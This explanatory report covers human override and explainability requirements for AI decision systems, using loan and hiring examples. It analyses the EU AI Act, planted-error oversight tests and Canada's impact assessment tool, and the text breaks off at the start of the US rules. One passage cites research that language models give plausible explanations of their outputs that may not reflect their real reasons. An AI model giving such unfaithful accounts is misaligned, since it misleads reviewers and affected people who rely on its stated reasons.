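# Human override and explainability as pre-launch requirements for AI decision systems

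## What override and explanation requirements ask for

Human override and explainability requirements are rules for computer systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a welfare benefit or a job interview. An override requirement obliges an organisation to give someone the power to reject or replace the system's output. An explainability requirement obliges it to give reasons for the output, either to its own staff or to the person affected. Legislators have written these duties into general AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, and into older fields of law, such as data protection and consumer credit. Some of these duties apply before launch, so developers have to build the override and the explanation into the system before it handles a real case.

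### A loan application, from score to letter

A nurse might apply online to a bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a used car. A scoring model gives her 560 points based on her income, debts and credit history. The bank's cutoff is 600, so the system marks the application "refuse". Regulators would call the software company that built the model the provider, the bank the deployer, and the nurse the person affected.

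Lenders differ in how they weigh scores and at what stage they use them, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, a US bank regulator. This bank sends refusals to a loan officer for review. The officer's screen shows the score, some reasons for it and a button marked "approve anyway". One of the reasons is an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. If the officer spots the mix-up and approves the loan, that is an override. Credit-risk managers call accepting an applicant the system rejected a low-side override, and refusing one it would accept a high-side override, according to the Open Risk Manual, a wiki for the trade.

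If the officer misses the mix-up and the bank sends a refusal letter, the nurse needs an explanation too. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, she can also demand human intervention when a lender has used automated processing to assess her. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, that includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to put her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Under Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, the explanation must cover the "logic and risks" involved. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). But a directive applies to lenders through national law, and Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had let the date pass without adopting its reform.

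### Where a person can step in

The bank could have given its loan officer a different role. If it requires approval before action, the application waits until the officer confirms the refusal. If it merely lets the officer reject outputs, the refusal takes effect on schedule unless someone intervenes. Requiring approval is often safer, though an officer with 200 files in the queue can end up confirming every refusal without reviewing it.

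A stop control halts the system itself. If the officer notices that every applicant from one postcode has failed since a software update, rejecting those outputs one at a time is impractical, and somebody has to be able to switch the system off. Which control a system needs depends on what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a factory robot, which might need a stop button, with a tool that assesses university applications, where letting staff overwrite or disregard a recommendation may be enough.

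Review after a complaint comes last and reaches the fewest people. By the time the nurse complains, the seller may have found another buyer for the car, and applicants who never complain get no review. A successful complaint gets the nurse her loan but leaves the faulty name matching in place for the next applicant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates real-time oversight, in which someone halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains or redesigns the system.

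### What makes an override usable

An "approve anyway" button helps only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the telling detail be available and that the reviewer detect it and interpret it correctly. The phone bill could be missed at any of these points. The screen might show only the total score, the bill might be buried on a fourth tab, or the officer might see it and mistake it for an ordinary debt. A reliable system makes noticing harder, because people who almost never see an error reasonably start to pay attention to other things.

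Reviewers also need enough time to check the system's decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Employers can also reduce the time spent on each review by setting targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, employees formally had to validate the notices, but management rewarded volume and many employees processed them without proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes the case in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

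The officer also needs the file behind the score, enough knowledge of lending to judge it, and the authority to override the score, which a job description cannot guarantee. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS, local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues suggest that paperwork can also discourage overrides, because reviewers who must file a report after each one may let a doubtful output stand if they cannot think of a good justification. The EDPS's later self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), includes a maximum workload per shift and "stop-the-line" authority that staff can use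 without fear of reprisal.

Finally, the officer must have a workable alternative to the system's output. If the officer rejects the refusal but can only rerun the same model on the same file, the score will be 560 again. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such controls, which appear to give influence but change nothing that matters. A manual credit assessment would be a real option, as would a way to correct the file before rescoring it.

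Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight as requiring power over the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control and "fitting intentions". They include the fourth condition because an officer can meet the first three and still not want to intervene. Some evidence supports including it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. According to the EDPS, the participants did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

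### Explanations for the reviewer and for the applicant

The loan officer, who has the whole file, wants help finding errors quickly. The nurse wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can contest. She would also see at once that the phone bill isn't hers, which the bank doesn't know. In this case, a letter that mentions the bill would probably do more to correct the error than anything on the officer's screen.

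Explanations come in several forms:

- A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. The phone bill took 55 points off the nurse's score, say, and her steady income added 15. SHAP and LIME are two common techniques for producing such figures.
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change: without the phone bill she would have scored 615, and the bank would have approved the loan.
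- Heat maps are for images. They colour the regions of a brain scan, for instance, that most influenced the output.
- Similar examples put past cases next to the present one, such as five earlier applicants with nearly the same file, and show how those turned out.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose. These days a language model usually writes it.

Any of these explanations can misdescribe the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. People easily confuse the two. Suppose the nurse's letter reads "your debts are high in relation to your income", but it was the phone bill that lowered her score. The stated reason is plausible but false, and she might spend a year paying down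 her debts and get the same refusal again. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people act on it.

Written rationales are especially at risk of sounding convincing without giving a system's real reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that language models' explanations of their own outputs are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. Fluent prose is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Nobody can directly observe a large model's reasoning to check its explanation, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions and can produce different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. For high-stakes decisions, many scholars recommend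 avoiding this difficulty by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead to overreliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Overreliance can also have other causes, such as when an officer approves a bad refusal because they are short of time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term under-reliance for rejecting advice that is right. One cause of under-reliance is overconfidence in one's own judgment.

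In many experiments, explanations have not reduced overreliance on AI, possibly because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in work described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Online workers received an AI system's solution to a maze, sometimes with an explanation. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, but a coloured path that visibly ran through a wall did, especially in the hardest mazes. Few errors in a loan file are as easy to see, so the result is better treated as a target for designers than as evidence that explanations of credit decisions will reduce overreliance.

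### A thousand decisions and 85 overrides

Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers look at all 1,000 and reverse 40 of the wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones.

| | System was right | System was wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Reviewer reversed the decision | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

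With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. The 85 overrides correct 40 errors and create 45, so the bank ends up with 105 errors instead of the 100 it would have had without reviewers.

These reviewers are not guessing, either. They reversed 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, so they were eight times as likely to reverse a decision if it was wrong. Picking 85 files at random would have left about 168 errors. Their trouble is that right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a small rate of mistaken reversals adds up. In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and *f* the share of right decisions that they reverse. The error rate after review is

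*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and this is lower than *e* only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Here the reviewers manage 8 and needed more than 9. The bar rises as systems improve: with an error rate of 2%, reviewers would have to be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change, does not show whether reviewers corrected errors or introduced them. In the example, they reversed 85 of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 8.5%. The rate would be the same if all 85 reversals had corrected wrong decisions, leaving 15 errors, or if all 85 had overturned right ones, leaving 185. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean that the system was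 good and the officers attentive, or that the officers had stopped thinking about the recommendations. A high override rate is not reassuring either. The EDPS treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign that the system has design flaws and should stay out of production until they are fixed.

The table's columns show the useful quantities: how many wrong outputs reviewers correct, how many right outputs they wrongly change, and how the final error count compares with that of the system working alone. To interpret these, it helps to use a distinction that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) borrow from signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence. A manager who tells reviewers to be more critical may change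 only their response bias, in which case both correct and mistaken overrides increase.

To get the numbers, a bank has to know the right answer in at least some cases, which is difficult in lending because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A planted-error test mixes known wrong outputs into the reviewer's ordinary work, such as a decision on an application with a stranger's phone bill in the file. Airport security software similarly inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. The bank also needs to include cases known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It can also re-examine a sample of the decisions that reviewers upheld. In the example, 60 of the 915 upheld decisions were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about six or seven errors.

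Another method is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, which shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind and in which direction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the system's answer when they were initially wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this two-step procedure, but 20 of the 22 used lay participants, so their figures are weak evidence of what trained loan officers would do.

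Even a correct count of errors gives every error the same weight. If the bank's reviewers look only at refusals, as in the nurse's case, the 40 good overrides give loans to people who should have had them, and the 45 bad ones give loans to people who cannot repay them. Whether the resulting 105 errors are worse than the original 100 depends on how much harm each kind does and who bears it, which is a reason to count low-side and high-side overrides separately.

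## The EU AI Act: oversight built in before a system is sold

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, works largely as a product safety law. Providers of high-risk systems must meet a list of requirements, including human oversight, before they put a system on the market. A provider must therefore work out how people could overrule a system before selling it, rather than leave that to the customer.

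An AI system can fall into the Act's high-risk category in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, hiring, education, credit scoring and migration control. Annex I covers AI embedded in products regulated by the EU product safety laws it lists. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, moved the start date for the Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for Annex I systems and adds that a grace period remains for systems already on the market.

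Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill eight warehouse jobs. Four hundred people apply. The tool scores them all and proposes 40 for interview, and a recruiter approves the list. One applicant has ten years' experience in Hungarian warehouses, but the tool can't read dates written with the year first, so it credits him with none and ranks him 213th.

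A provider may conclude that its Annex III system isn't high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers make this judgement themselves, and no authority reviews it before launch. One ground for the exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can undermine that condition, because a tool meant only to support a decision may still sway it. The software company would struggle to use this ground because its tool ranks applicants before any recruiter has assessed them.

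### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 contains the oversight requirement. The Omnibus postponed it without changing its wording, as *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act shows. The article's first paragraph requires a design, including a suitable interface, that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A screen that listed only the 40 proposed names would arguably fail, because the recruiter could remove a weak candidate but would never see the man in 213th place.

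Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. In hiring, an obvious misuse is to reject every applicant ranked below the top 40 without reading their applications.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

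- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. The recruiter would need to know that the tool handles some date formats badly, and to be able to spot it when that happens.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a prediction of job performance or a measure of similarity to past hires, and she should know which.
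- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She might ignore the ranking and read the applications herself, add the Hungarian applicant to the shortlist, or withdraw a rejection that has already gone out.
- (e) Intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state. For this tool, that could mean that new applications wait in a queue and no rejection emails leave the building.

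The duty on automation bias is oddly weak. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, yet it requires only that reviewers be enabled to stay aware of the bias, not that the bias be reduced. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They think the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph requires measures that make the bias less likely. That seems the better reading, since a warning that changes nobody's behaviour adds little to oversight, but courts will not be able to settle the question until the provision applies.

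Providers could also warn users too much. A company worried about liability might fill the recruiter's screen with warnings that the tool may be unreliable. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the resulting bad overrides would harm both the employer and the people whose correct results a reviewer had overturned.

### Measures built in and measures left to the employer

Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others before the sale for the deployer to carry out. The software company could build in a flag for every CV with dates that the tool failed to read, and a button that restores an applicant to the list. It could leave the supermarket to cap the number of applications per recruiter per day and to have someone read a sample of the low-ranked ones.

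The supermarket learns its share of the oversight from the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to be complete, correct and comprehensible, and requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must also cover the human oversight the system needs, according to the summary in DATUREX's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*.

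Article 26 then governs the supermarket's use of the tool. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 also leaves the supermarket free to organise its own resources, so the supermarket largely decides how many recruiters it has and what their daily targets are.

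Drawing on the psychological literature, Laux and Ruschemeier list causes of automation bias that include tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the employer controls most of the rest, yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should cover it too. Even then, an employer could comply with both articles and still make a decision that counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

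### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second review catches fewer errors if it depends on the first. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring two confirmations also loses more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, almost 10% will be lost. A draft European standard on oversight has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technically blocking matches that nobody has reviewed, according to the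 table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Testing before the sale

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market. The tests must ensure that the system complies with the whole section of the Act that contains Article 14, so on a plain reading the provider has to test the human oversight as well as the ranking. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose, so the provider has to decide what is good enough before it sees the results.

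Article 9 doesn't describe what an oversight test would look like. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests a planted-error test in a non-binding guide that came out of a Spanish pilot scheme. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before release and in training to see whether staff notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose, so the test checks correction as well as detection.

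For the recruitment tool, the test could hide 20 misread CVs among several hundred that were read correctly. If the recruiters restored 16 of the 20 applicants, their rate would be 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. If they restored 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to between about 74% and 85%. A company that had set its threshold at 70% would need a test of roughly the larger size to show that it had passed.

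AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could become a real one. But recruiters who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so their scores are likely to overstate how well they catch errors in everyday work. Airport security software inserts fictitious threats during real shifts. A hiring tool could insert invented applicants in the same way if it reliably withdrew them before anyone acted on them, though if it failed to do so, a real applicant might lose an interview.

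For high-risk uses, AESIA also generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It is less favorable to letting the system act and allowing a person to reverse the result later, since harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Validating each action is sensible for insulin dosing, but with 400 job applications its value depends on staffing. The experiment in which people had under 15 seconds per student answer suggests that validation can suffer under time pressure.

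Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should also record both its own proposal and the person's final decision, because the supermarket couldn't calculate its override rate without them.

### Who checks, and what the file contains

No outsider has to check the recruitment tool before the company sells it. Article 43 requires providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring systems, to follow a procedure called internal control. (The Omnibus amended this article, and the Commission's online edition still has the earlier wording.) The company itself checks its quality management system, technical documentation, and design and development process, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.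 If it later modifies the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

Providers of biometric systems covered by point 1 of Annex III may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where those exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. This body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment required by the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses, but must first consider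 how well internal control has worked.

For everything else, scrutiny comes after the sale. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as the law firm Steptoe notes. If the authority asked about the recruitment tool, a good file would contain roughly this:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment covering misread CVs, unfair selection and foreseeable misuse, with a judgement on the remaining risk | Software company | Article 9 |
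| Test plan with metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and the results | Software company | Article 9 |
| List of oversight measures built in and measures left to the employer | Software company | Article 14 |
| Instructions for use | Software company | Article 13 |
| Manuals for the recruiter's screen, the forced-error mode and the stop control | Software company | AESIA's guide |
| Record of the self-assessment | Software company | Article 43 |
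| Recruiters' names, training and authority to override | Supermarket | Article 26 |
| Procedure saying when a recruiter must approve a decision | Supermarket | AESIA's guide |
| Results of the forced-error test on its own recruiters | Supermarket | AESIA's guide |
| Notice to applicants | Supermarket | Article 26 |
| Logs of each proposal and each final decision | Supermarket | Article 26 and AESIA's guide |

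AESIA's own list is longer but, in one respect, less useful. The first 24 of its 32 documents are requirements and manuals for other articles of the Act, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Only one document concerns forced errors, a manual describing the function. The list has no entry for the results, so a company could assemble all 32 documents without recording whether any reviewer had caught a planted error.

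Many deployers still lack even basic paperwork. Common gaps include oversight documentation and a written explanation of why a system does or does not count as high-risk, according to an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

An authority that suspects poor oversight will also find it hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on decisions. If the logs show that a recruiter approved 40 names and 360 rejections in three minutes, an expert would have some evidence of poor oversight.

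### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

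The Hungarian applicant would ask the supermarket, since the duty falls on the deployer. A useful answer would be that the recruiter read only the top 40 applications and the tool ranked his 213th, mainly for a lack of warehouse experience. He would see the mistake immediately. If the chain said only that it had received many strong applications and used software to help sort them, he would have nothing to contest. BEUC (2026), the European consumer federation, insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AESIA's guide goes further in its example of a system that awards social aid. The system should be able to give families a plain-language explanation of why they were refused and what would have had to be different.

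The supermarket can give the useful answer only if the tool records reasons for each applicant. Article 13 may not guarantee that, because it ties the provider's duty of transparency to the obligations in the Act's section on providers and deployers, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A careful buyer would make recording these reasons a requirement in the purchase contract.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. That article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

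### The standards are late

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet dated July, lists only one of the main standards for high-risk systems as published, EN 18286 on quality management. The standards on risk management, transparency and human oversight were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which bears on testing under Article 9, went out for comment in May. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed in August, and DIN took comments on it until 7 October.

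That draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. It also covers overloaded reviewers and cases where a person can't technically intervene in time. Testing for automation bias has its own clause, which is less than a page long. The draft is aimed mainly at providers and is not specific to any sector, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a single detection rate for every system.

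The standards bodies can skip the formal vote on an overdue AI standard if the response to the draft is positive, and address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight draft skips the vote, any objection to its thin treatment of testing would have to wait for the second edition.

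According to the law firm CMS, the Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, so the duties will begin on time even if the standards are late. If providers of biometric systems then have no standard or common specification to apply, they must use a notified body rather than check the systems themselves.

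Official guidance is incomplete too. The Commission has adopted *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but these cover Article 50, a separate set of duties in force since August 2026, and don't explain how to comply with Article 14. AESIA offers its guide for use until the standards are ready.

### Should the Act set a detection rate?

The main objection to Article 14 is that it requires that people be able to oversee a system, but not that they catch its errors. A company could supply the flag, the button and the training slides, and still sell a tool whose users miss nine out of ten mistakes. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists of such measures with empirical tests, in which people oversee a system for a set time and researchers count the errors they detect and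 correct. They warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the company is allowed to justify it afterwards.

Defenders of the Act can reply that no fixed rate would suit every use. Langer and colleagues themselves stress how much the job of oversight varies. Someone supervising a self-driving car has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in ethical judgement.

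The arithmetic supports the defenders. If recruiters reverse 70% of a tool's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones, their review lowers a 10% error rate to 7.5% but raises a 4% error rate to 6%. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that required reviewers to catch 70% of wrong decisions, even though review increases errors in the second.

But this rules out only a universal rate. Each provider could still state a rate for its own system and a limit on mistaken reversals, and Article 9 already seems to require something close to that. The main weakness is that the software company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and under internal control nobody else has to see any of this before the sale. The company also tests with whatever reviewers it can find, who may be less tired and better trained than the supermarket's.

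Some errors can't be tested for in this way. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool misses the provider's target, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter might reasonably see no unfairness, and the 80% figure doesn't determine whether the tool breaks EU discrimination law. Testers would have to decide what fairness requires before they could plant such a case in a test and mark the answers right or wrong.

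Testing also costs money. It takes people who know how to run user studies, and a company may have to repeat it when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues don't want testing to become an undue burden on providers and deployers. They suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by starting with a checklist and testing only where the results are unclear. That order looks wrong for a recruitment tool, because good paperwork will produce clear checklist results even when recruiters miss errors. A planted-error test would be fairly cheap if it were limited to mistakes with a known right answer, such as misread dates. If the file had to contain the threshold and the score, a regulator could at least dispute them.

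## Canada and the United States: rules for government agencies before launch

The EU's AI Act places most of its pre-launch duties on the companies that sell AI systems. Canada and the United States have rules for the federal agencies that use them, whether the agencies build or buy the systems. Canada's rules are in a directive from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that manages the public service. The American rules are in a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and usually cited as M-25-21. Neither document is a statute. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article, describes the American memo and its predecessor as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures.

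### Canada: a questionnaire sets the requirements

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems where an officer makes the final decision. A department that wants software to decide disability benefit claims therefore can't avoid the rules by having an officer confirm each decision.

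Before the software handles a real claim, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points, and questions about impact, such as how reversible the decision is, for up to 52. Questions about the algorithm, including whether its outputs can be explained, account for only 15. The score, as a percentage, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

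A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for mitigation has its risk score cut by 15%, which can move a system down a level. If the disability software scored 99 points, or 59%, it would be at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction would lower its score to 84, just under 50%, and put it at Level II, where the software may decide claims by itself. The mitigation questions cover useful safeguards, such as audit trails, recourse and privacy, but none of these replaces an official who reads the file before a refusal goes out.

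The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about the data behind a product it bought could therefore score lower than one that examined the data and found problems. An outside expert might notice this, but outside experts don't review systems that score low enough for Level I.

### Stricter requirements at higher levels

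The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft on which it had consulted, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), sets out these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts consulted | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
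| Explanation | General description online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Who approves the launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The final text numbers its sections differently from the draft, so some wording may also have changed. But under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

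Under the draft, a department that refuses a claim at Level II or above would have to explain to the claimant in plain language what mainly drove the software's output, such as the weights of certain factors, and how officers used that output. The second part could be more revealing, since an honest department would have to disclose when an officer had merely confirmed the software's score. Departments would also have to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. For instance, a cluster of overrides on one type of claim may point to an error in the software.

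Peer review comes before launch, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for it. Reviewers, who normally need at least five years' relevant experience, check the department's questionnaire answers, data and model documentation. At Level IV they must produce at least two independent reports. The department publishes the review or a summary before launch, and can reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives reasons.

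Under the guide, reviewers should see where officers can intervene and what training they receive, but they don't need to see evidence that the officers catch wrong outputs. This is a strange omission at Levels III and IV, where the officers are the main safeguard.

### A system that scored 46

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that handles federal pay, has published an assessment with a raw risk score of 54. It appears to concern the pay-backlog AI assistant listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The 15% deduction for mitigation lowered the score to 46, which placed the system at Level II.

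That score required the department to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a summary of it. At that level, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also required the department to post a plain-language notice that it was using the system and to explain any decision that denied someone a benefit or service. The department did not need special approval to launch the system, and a human did not have to make the final decision.

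A lower score removes most of these requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the workload of benefit claims reports a score of 30, which is Level I. The system needed no peer review or notice, only a general explanation published online. The 2024 draft would require notice at every level.

### The United States: minimum practices for high-impact AI

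M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo in April 2025. Its minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. As in Canada, the rules apply even when a human oversees the decision. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

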